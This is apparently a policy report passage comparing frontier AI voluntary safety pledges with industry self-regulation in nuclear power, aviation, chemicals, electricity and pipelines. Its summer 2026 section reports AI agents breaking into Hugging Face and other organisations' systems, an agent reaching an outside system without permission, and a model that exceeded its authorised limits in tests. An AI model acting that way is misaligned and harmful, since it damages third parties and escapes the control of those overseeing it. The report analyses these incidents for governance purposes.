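A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework serious efforts, but limited because each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to reveal. These policies are still more specific than either joint pledge. Anthropic's used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was building. It would be clear if a company broke that promise, and keeping it could be very expensive.

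Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors carried on, since the least careful developers would then set the pace. The new policy relies more on Anthropic publishing its safety plans and risk assessments.

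The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had competitors. The new condition also removes the pledge when people would most want it. In a close race, no developer has a significant lead, so Anthropic no longer promises to stop.

In the company's defence, it changed the promise openly instead of ignoring it, and outsiders now have a more accurate idea of what it would do. California law also allowed the change, as long as the company published the new text and its reasons.

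Other companies had already made their promises depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements, after saying so publicly, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Each condition makes sense for the company that wrote it, but together they mean that one careless developer could free several careful ones from their promises. Joint pledges are supposed to solve this prisoner's dilemma.

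### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House accord, the newest joint pledge, is only a page long. It describes four layers of checks: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin judges the accord by the legal standards for agreements made by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, where he was deputy director. The committee negotiates binding agreements with companies whose foreign investments could threaten national security, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Martin finds that the accord leaves all of these requirements for others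 to meet.

Martin's evidence is the accord's wording. It says "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a statement about what it believes it should do. The firmer word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

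The closing sentence is a little stronger than that. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories say they consider the controls and audits critical and "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Never hiring an auditor would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. But the quoted text sets no deadline for an auditor to start and no minimum amount of work, so a company could satisfy it with a brief and superficial audit.

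Outsiders would also find it difficult to check the rest. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, criticised the accord for not defining "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or proposing a way to measure them. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. No federal agency supervises compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

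Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither signed the accord. Both companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

Some commentators are more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered. The National Law Review gives some reasons for such a view. The companies know things about their models that regulators may not, and a law that prescribed every safeguard could soon be obsolete. Six of the largest technology firms have now endorsed the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own controls work, which goes further than the 2023 commitments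 did on auditing.

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, objects that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is compatible with much of Cato's praise, since an outside audit is a good idea but may be nearly worthless if the company chooses its scope. The two assessments differ over whether the companies can be trusted to fill in the details. The companies' regular meetings will provide some evidence, since they could produce standards with numbers and dates, as the carmakers did, or just another general statement of best practices.

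Martin doubts that better wording would be enough, because the accord doesn't change what companies earn by racing ahead. He thinks moving money, staff and computing power from capability to safety makes business sense only if the extra safety work is at least as profitable. He cites a report that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, which leaves it under great pressure to keep selling better models. The accord might ease that pressure slightly if the government's support for the meetings means that it won't use competition law against companies that coordinate on safety, but Martin says it is unclear whether Trump's signature means this.

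In mid-2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the governments to accept if government and civil society could take part and the results were enforceable. This earlier proposal suggests a compromise for the accord that would keep its four layers but replace "should" with "shall".

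### The summer of 2026

Events that summer tested all these promises. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed further incidents. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of which may turn out to be minor.

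The companies then did several things that no regulator is known to have ordered:

- **Disclosure.** OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR published an independent investigation of it. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026).
- **Pauses.** OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.
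- **A shelved release.** In late September OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (2026) reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

One can read this as voluntary restraint working. The companies gave up time and probably money within weeks, while the bill that would let US officials suspend a dangerous model had still not become law in December. Disclosure also carried legal risk. Nautilus reports that on the day of the accord, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A company that cared only about its next product would have said as little as possible and carried on training. Anthropic also paused in August without a pledge that required it to, six months after removing one that might have.

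On the less favourable reading, the restraint came too late. The pauses of August and September followed intrusions into other people's systems, and the disclosures were not entirely spontaneous. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, but the tests it concerned went back to April.

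The promises also did too little to address what happens before a release. In 2023 the companies promised to make sure products were safe before releasing them, partly by testing their cyber capabilities. In several of the 2026 incidents, the testing itself went wrong. The Seoul text did cover risks during training, but only "as appropriate". The accord now calls for controls to stop models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways, a sensible addition that the companies made after such access had occurred.

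The August pause doesn't seem to have fixed the problem either, since an agent in training reached an outside system without permission about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The pause also did little to delay progress. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a two-week pause would leave that length only about 7 per cent shorter than it would otherwise have been. A short pause can still be valuable if a company uses it to install better controls, but OpenAI decided for itself when its controls were good enough to resume.

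The incidents don't prove that binding law would have done better. California's statute had been in force since January, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, although the Commission couldn't enforce them until three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Neither law prevented the attack, and both leave developers a lot of freedom over how they test and contain their models, so they resemble the voluntary frameworks in the respect that mattered most here.

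The shelved release is the best evidence for voluntary restraint, because OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests before the public could use the model. But it did so after months of bad publicity, while members of Congress were introducing bills to control the industry. Some of the restraint may have come from fear of legislation. If so, a government that promised never to legislate could expect less restraint.

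## Comparing sectors where industry runs its own safety programmes: nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

Frontier developers have made voluntary commitments for only a few years, but nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies have run their own safety programmes for decades. All three programmes grew out of accidents that frightened the public, and a government agency already regulated each industry. Their results have differed a lot, which helps show what a voluntary programme needs in order to work.

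### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that meeting the government's requirements wasn't enough and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

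INPO sends a team to each plant to evaluate how well the company runs it. These visits took place roughly every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO's standards are stricter than the legal minimum, but each company chooses how to meet them. INPO also studies failures and near misses and warns other plants that could have the same problem.

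INPO's evaluation teams include staff on loan from other companies, so it could have had the same weakness as the accounting firms that reviewed each other before Enron. But INPO also has its own permanent experts, and a company can't replace it with a more lenient evaluator, whereas an AI developer in Illinois will be able to replace its auditor.

INPO can also put pressure on the executives responsible for a plant that gets a bad evaluation. It grades plants numerically and shows chief executives a ranking of them at a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can go to the company's board. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists new leadership and a shutdown among the possible results. INPO also sends its reports to an insurer that the companies sponsor,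 and a plant's rating affects its premiums.

Companies gave INPO this much power because they expected an accident at any plant to hurt all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, takes its title from this idea. But fear of another accident wasn't enough to give INPO this much power at first. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority only after senior executives reviewed how it worked.

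The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up the industry's own programme by licensing plants, inspecting them and fining companies that break its rules. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

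INPO keeps its reports from the public. Its officials told GAO that companies would be less candid if outsiders could read them, and would aim to satisfy the rules instead of trying to do better. This is plausible, but in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC didn't issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway.

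A good voluntary programme can also tempt a regulator to do less. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of how companies managed their plants in 1981, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. But in 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. By then, NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that companies had disclosed any serious problems described in them.

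American nuclear plants have become much safer by most measures. Around 1980 a typical reactor had several automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. Reactors' output also rose from a little over half of their capacity to around 90 per cent. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then, and even if each had a one-in-5,000 chance of melting down every year, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of no meltdowns in that time.

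Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. From the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave companies another reason to avoid breakdowns. Wolak and Taylor, who compare the regulation of nuclear power with that of finance, count INPO as one of several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success.

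### Aviation

Pilots and mechanics notice many mistakes that don't cause an accident, but they have little reason to report their own if they could lose their licence for it. The FAA tried to collect such reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA removes their names before it shares what it has learned.

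The FAA also encourages reporting by generally not fining people or suspending their licences if they break a rule unintentionally and tell NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Many airlines have similar schemes for their own staff. Since 2007 they have also pooled safety reports and flight data in a national database, with the airlines' names removed, so an airline can learn that others have had the same near miss. In a summary that NHTSA published in 2016, the FAA credits voluntary reporting with improvements in training, operations and maintenance.

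Aviation's best-known safety target came from government. In 1996 two crashes, one off New York and one in Florida, killed 340 people, and President Clinton appointed a commission on aviation safety. In February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to work out how to meet it.

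The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides by consensus, and its members voluntarily commit to the measures it chooses. Its government and industry members first took on problems that had caused over three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997, according to *Aviation Safety*, a GAO report from 2000. One of these problems was pilots mistakenly flying working aircraft into the ground. US airlines began voluntarily installing better ground-warning systems in the late 1990s, and in 2000 the FAA made them compulsory, with a deadline of 2005 for existing aircraft.

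The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. That is about 16 per cent a year, slightly faster than the commission's target required. The comparison isn't exact, because the target was for the rate of fatal accidents, while the risk of death also depends on how many people each accident kills.

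CAST's share of the credit is also unclear. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the fall to the measures CAST introduced, while the FAA gives part of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. As with INPO, nearly the whole industry took part, so there is no good comparison group. The case for CAST is still fairly strong, because CAST chose in advance which causes of death to target, and accidents from those causes became much rarer.

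The government set a much weaker target for private flying, aiming to reduce fatal accidents by about 20 per cent, to 350 in 2007. Airlines are few enough to meet in one room and employ full-time safety staff, but a programme for private flying has to reach a huge number of individual pilots.

CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025, which required a fall of only about 4.5 per cent a year. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then found records of thousands of earlier times when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport. Even good warnings from a reporting system don't prevent accidents if nobody acts on them.

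The FAA's legal powers backed aviation's industry-run safety programmes. Airlines cannot ignore the FAA because it can ground an aircraft or an airline, and it can make a voluntary measure mandatory, as it did with ground-warning systems. Its checks have sometimes failed, however, notably on the 737 MAX.

### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, not just Union Carbide. The share of people with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40 to 58 per cent over the 1980s, according to its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association. In 1989 the association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

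Members promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association didn't specify how much they had to achieve. King and Lenox explain that a company could meet the commitment to reduce waste by using less office paper or redesigning a factory. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

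The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Competition law also limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking an agreement. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Government agencies regulated pollution and workplace safety, but none checked whether companies kept their Responsible Care promises.

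Most chemical companies never joined the industry association's safety programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members. American law also requires factories to report their toxic emissions, which gave the researchers data that the association didn't control.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. Large, well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but so were companies with dirty plants.

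After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, though the gap was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points.

This doesn't show that membership made companies worse, because those that joined may have had plants that were harder to clean up, or may have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox therefore also tracked how companies changed after joining or leaving, and found no significant effect. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test could easily have missed an effect. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme hadn't helped, but less confident that it had done harm.

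Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from existing differences between members and non-members. Their working paper illustrates the method with a hypothetical case in which local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then also becomes more likely to be a member, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. They used this kind of outside influence on membership to estimate its effect.

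Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equalled more than three years of that decline. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it easier to clean up another, which may not be quite true. The exact size of the increase is also doubtful, because *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the working paper version, found a rise of only 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some calculations. But neither version found that members reduced their pollution more than similar non-members.

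King and Lenox suggest that membership could make pollution worse if outsiders can't see how well each company performs. Joining then gives a company some protection from criticism and lawsuits, so it can put less effort into controlling pollution.

The results on accidents are much better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

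The difference between pollution and accidents may come from who is harmed. An explosion can destroy a company's own factory and injure its staff, so managers have good reason to use what they learn from other members. Ordinary pollution mostly harms people outside the company. If this explanation is right, voluntary programmes work best where companies already want the result and need help achieving it.

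The association later made the programme stricter. In 2002 it announced that members would need certificates from independent auditors, with the first audits to be completed by the end of 2007. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, says a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

Certification doesn't seem to have changed the results much. A preliminary study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared plants before and after certification was introduced and found no significant effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both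 studies could have missed a small improvement.

One likely reason is that the auditors check a company's management system, not its emissions. A company has to show that it sets environmental goals and reviews its progress, but the certificate doesn't require it to keep pollution below any particular level. The NRC had a similar problem in 1984, when its inspectors examined how managers ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio but didn't foresee the equipment failures that later disabled the system feeding water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC then began inspecting the equipment itself. Illinois's AI audits could have the same weakness if auditors check that a developer followed its safety framework without testing its models.

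The share of Responsible Care's activities covered by laws and regulations also rose, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. This doesn't show that the programme caused the laws, but companies had practised many of the activities for years before they became compulsory.

### Whether frontier developers meet the same conditions

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They think voluntary programmes can be important because frontier developers have expertise and resources that can help with new risks. They address most of their recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, but two to national regulators, so they don't think companies should be left to organise voluntary action alone.

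Simpson and colleagues chose two industries where joint industry efforts had been key to improving safety, which may make the prospects for industry-run programmes look better than they are. Studying successes is a sensible way to learn how a good programme works, but it can't show how often such programmes succeed. The pollution results from Responsible Care are a reason not to assume that they usually do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that fields rarely try to govern their own dangerous technology.

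Five conditions seem to have helped the nuclear and aviation programmes. The table compares these programmes with chemicals in the 1990s and frontier AI in December 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Few companies | Yes | Fairly few airlines and manufacturers | No | Yes, for now |
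| A mature regulator behind the programme | Yes | Yes | Regulators existed but didn't enforce the programme | No |
| Agreed measures of safety | Yes | Yes | For emissions and accidents, but the programme set no targets | No |
| No race to release | Yes | Companies compete, but need approval for new aircraft | Ordinary competition | No |

The incidents of summer 2026 hurt the whole AI industry's reputation to some extent. Members of Congress responded with bills that would cover every frontier developer, not only those whose agents had broken into other people's systems. But a developer known for caution might win customers when a careless rival has an accident. Utilities had no similar opportunity after Three Mile Island, because people who feared nuclear power didn't want another company's reactor either.

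Shared damage also isn't enough by itself, since the chemical industry had plenty of it. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do. AI developers could likewise respond to an accident with better publicity. This is less likely to work if outsiders can see how safe each company is.

**There are few companies.** This condition holds better than any of the others. INPO had 27 members at the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and there are fewer frontier developers. The developers' chief executives could easily meet in one room to look at a ranking. Six of them or their deputies already met at the White House to sign the accord.

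The number of AI developers could grow, though. Nobody can open a nuclear plant without an NRC licence, so INPO didn't have to worry about newcomers refusing to join. A new AI developer can train a powerful model without joining anything, and some of the strongest developers are in China. Even established companies don't always take part. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and Microsoft stayed out of the accord.

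AI mostly fails to meet the condition of having a mature regulator. The NRC could inspect a plant that INPO was worried about and close it, but no American agency has comparable power over frontier developers. The European Commission comes closest, but its enforcement powers are new. If an industry group found that a member was hiding a dangerous model, there might be no authority it could tell that could act quickly.

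INPO's history is a poor argument for copying it without also copying the NRC, as some people want to do. Claims Journal (2010) reported that when a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by charging careless developers more, which would give those developers a reason to improve before an accident. But nuclear insurers have decades of comparable information about each plant from INPO's evaluations, while AI insurers would start with very little.

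The FAA can set a safety target in deaths per 100 million people on board, and it is clear what counts as a death. Frontier AI has no equivalent agreed measure. A count of incidents would be hard to interpret. A company could have more incidents than its rivals because its models are more dangerous, because more people use them, or because it looks harder for problems. AISI's hacking tests measure what a model can do, not how safely its developer controls it.

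Developers could agree on a definition of a serious incident and publish how many they had per million hours their agents worked, without waiting for a law. The Frontier Model Forum says the mechanisms for sharing such information are still at an early stage and recommends learning from aviation and nuclear energy.

Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes would need some changes to work for AI. Pilots report partly to keep their licences, but AI engineers don't have licences and are more likely to fear being fired. Their employers fear lawsuits and bad publicity. A government could protect staff who report to a neutral body and promise not to fine a company for an honest mistake that it reports promptly. It shouldn't promise to keep every report secret, since people outside the company may need to know that a model has reached their systems.

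The biggest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is that nuclear companies weren't racing to release products. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear companies, and most of them sold electricity to customers who had no other supplier. A company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but it didn't lose its customers. A frontier developer that delays a model can lose customers and investors, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly for this reason.

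Airlines compete hard on fares and routes but still cooperate on safety by sharing data about near misses. Sharing this data does little harm to their business and helps them all avoid crashes. AI developers could probably share some information in the same way, such as how an agent escaped from a test, though this would be harder if the explanation revealed how the developer had trained its model.

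Sharing information is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a release. Airlines couldn't fly a new aircraft until the FAA had approved it, so they didn't have to decide among themselves whether it was safe enough to sell. The aviation programme is therefore good evidence that frontier developers could learn from each other's accidents, but very little evidence that they would hold back a profitable model because their competitors asked them to.

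## Comparing sectors where binding law took over: electricity, pipelines, offshore drilling and medicines

Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies still run their own safety programmes. But in electricity, pipeline security, offshore drilling and medicines, important safety practices were voluntary until a disaster led Congress or a regulator to make them compulsory. These four cases give some idea of how quickly binding law can replace a voluntary arrangement, and how much the change helps.

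### Electricity

In November 1965 a blackout cut off power to 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Congress considered a bill to expand federal oversight of the grid, but the utilities opposed it and proposed a council of their own. In 1968 they founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote standards that its members followed voluntarily.

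Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, think there was a reasonable case for this at the time. Each utility had a monopoly in its area, so it could charge customers for the cost of reliability and earn a profit on the investment. It also had good reason to watch its neighbours, because a failure in one system can spread to others through connected lines.

Competition weakened both incentives. In the 1990s Congress and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened transmission lines to independent power producers, and in some places utilities could no longer pass on what they spent on reliability. A federal task force concluded that the voluntary system had become "clearly unsustainable".

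NERC had already reached a similar view. According to its *Milestones*, NERC began in 1987 to distinguish what its members "shall" do from what they "should" do, but it couldn't enforce either. Its board said in 1992 that compliance ought to be mandatory. After two large blackouts in the west in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. In 1999 NERC and other industry groups agreed on the text of a proposed law, but Congress passed one only after another blackout.

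On 14 August 2003 an overloaded line in Ohio touched a tree that the utility FirstEnergy should have trimmed. An alarm failed, and poorly trained operators didn't stop the trouble from spreading. About 50 million people lost power, and the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The U.S. Department of Energy (2004) reported that investigators had found seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards, and that the causes were strikingly similar to those of earlier blackouts. Because the industry had known for years what to do, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) made mandatory compliance, with substantial penalties, its first recommendation.

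Ontario had made NERC's standards compulsory in May 2002, but it still lost power because the failure began in Ohio, where the standards were voluntary. A state that regulates its own AI developers is in a similar position if a model developed elsewhere can break into its computer systems.

President George W. Bush signed the law in August 2005, and compliance became mandatory on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. That was three years and ten months after the blackout and about 15 years after NERC's board had called for it. The change would probably have taken longer if NERC hadn't already turned its guidance into measurable standards, but many of these were still flawed. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) records that the commission approved only 83 of 107 proposed standards and required significant improvements to 56 of the 83, which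 it chose to enforce while NERC revised them.

NERC still writes the standards. FERC approves a standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest, and either body can then enforce it (FERC, 2020). But the law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, which makes it harder for the commission to overrule the industry.

The industry also has most of the votes. More than 400 organisations vote on NERC's standards, and only 11 of them are electricity users or government bodies. Voters belong to ten groups, such as generators and transmission owners, and a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. Groups with fewer than ten voters have less weight. If each voter in these small groups counts for a tenth of a full group, users and governments together have about 14 per cent of the vote, much less than the third they would need to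 block a weak standard. Macey and colleagues calculate that a large utility can vote in as many as five groups.

This process was slow, though not by the standards of American regulation. In 2010 a standard took an average of 21.7 months to pass through NERC, compared with more than seven years for a typical OSHA workplace safety rule. FERC was still unhappy and issued several critical orders in one day in March 2010, including one that gave NERC six months to produce a standard it had delayed.

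It is hard to say how much mandatory standards improved reliability. Levi McAllister and Kelly Dawson wrote a favourable early assessment for *The Electricity Journal* in March 2010. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010), no outage like those of 1965, 1977 and 2003 had occurred when a company was in full compliance. But there were only three such blackouts in the 42 years to 2007, or about one every 14 years. At that rate, there was roughly an 80 per cent chance that the next three years would pass without one even if the standards had no effect.

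The energy lawyer Steve Huntoon argues that the standards have had little measurable impact because they can prevent relatively few outages. His view has some support, since weather caused at least eight of the ten most severe disruptions between 2009 and 2014. The clearest sign of improvement is limited to one known cause of outages, which companies could control. Electric Energy Online, a trade magazine, reports that outages from trees growing into power lines trended downward after NERC began enforcing a tree-trimming standard.

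Binding law also covers only the practices written into it. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to 10 million people in Texas, and at least 246 people in the state died. NERC had explained how equipment failed in an earlier cold spell, but Texas grid operators had ignored its recommendations. The grid had been under mandatory standards for more than 13 years, but following much of the advice on preparing for winter was still voluntary.

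### Copying the electricity model for AI

In an essay for CEPA, a think tank, Christopher Covino proposes the same arrangement for AI. Congress would let an industry body write and enforce safety standards for developers, perhaps building on the Frontier Model Forum. A technically competent agency would approve the standards and could request new ones.

Covino's case is partly political. He thinks Republicans and the industry would block a conventional regulator, but notes that Republicans sponsored a scheme similar to his for cybersecurity at water utilities, with industry support. AI companies would prefer no regulation, but they might accept his scheme over a conventional regulator. It would also put duties on the companies that build models. He thinks American policy has concentrated too much on the banks and hospitals that use them.

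He accepts that people will worry about lax standards and companies policing themselves, and he wants strong oversight and a role for civil society. He also points out that the grid's system developed over decades. NERC had been writing standards for nearly 40 years before anybody could enforce them across the United States. A new body for AI would have to enforce standards it had barely begun to write.

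The conditions that made self-regulation reasonable for the grid are mostly missing in AI. Macey and colleagues look for expertise, incentives for companies to police each other, and interests that match the public's. Developers have the expertise, but a careless developer hurts its rivals less than a careless utility hurts neighbouring utilities, so developers have less reason to police each other. Competition, which broke down the grid's voluntary system, has also been part of frontier AI from the start.

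This is a good argument against leaving AI standards voluntary, but a weaker one against letting industry draft binding ones. If Congress copied the NERC model, it would need to change the voting. Macey and colleagues think incumbent utilities use NERC's process to protect the kinds of power plant they already own. Large AI developers could similarly write standards that suit their own methods and are needlessly expensive for a newcomer. A government could reduce this risk by giving independent experts and the public enough votes to block a standard, and by letting the agency write its own if the industry's draft is inadequate.

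### Pipelines

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security, and for years it relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found serious weaknesses in this oversight. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had told TSA that their systems had no critical facilities, and the guidelines didn't define "critical" clearly enough to show that these answers were wrong. TSA's pipeline security staff had also ranged from one to 14 people over the previous few years.

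Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked the company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. They had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran out.

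TSA's first order took effect three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, name a coordinator officials could reach at any time, and compare their security with the existing guidelines. A second order in July required specific technical protections. TSA could move this fast because Congress had already given it the power to issue emergency security directives without the usual public consultation.

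TSA kept most of the first order, though it relaxed the reporting deadline to 24 hours in 2022. The second order caused much more trouble. Operators complained that it prescribed measures designed for office computers, and that some of these didn't suit the equipment that controls a pipeline and could even interrupt its operation. Many asked TSA to let them use other measures instead.

In July 2022, after about a year, TSA rewrote the second order around outcomes, replacing a set of rules with something closer to principles. Operators had to separate their office networks from their control systems, restrict access, detect intrusions and fix known flaws, but they could propose their own methods in a plan for TSA to approve. They also had to test whether the plan worked.

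A few months of consultation might have produced the better version of the directive at the start, but the pipelines would have had no binding protection during those months, and nobody knew whether another attack was coming. TSA could also correct its mistake fairly easily, since revising a directive is much simpler than getting Congress to amend a statute. The experience strongly supports starting with reporting and contact duties in an emergency, but gives weaker support for prescribing technical controls as quickly.

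The emergency orders also had to be renewed every year. TSA didn't propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. There is little public evidence on how much these measures have improved security, partly because operators don't publish their weaknesses.

### Offshore drilling

In 1991 the US agency that regulated offshore drilling suggested that oil companies manage safety systematically, through steps such as analysing hazards, controlling changes to equipment and investigating accidents. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published a recommended practice along these lines in 1993. The agency encouraged companies to follow it but didn't require them to.

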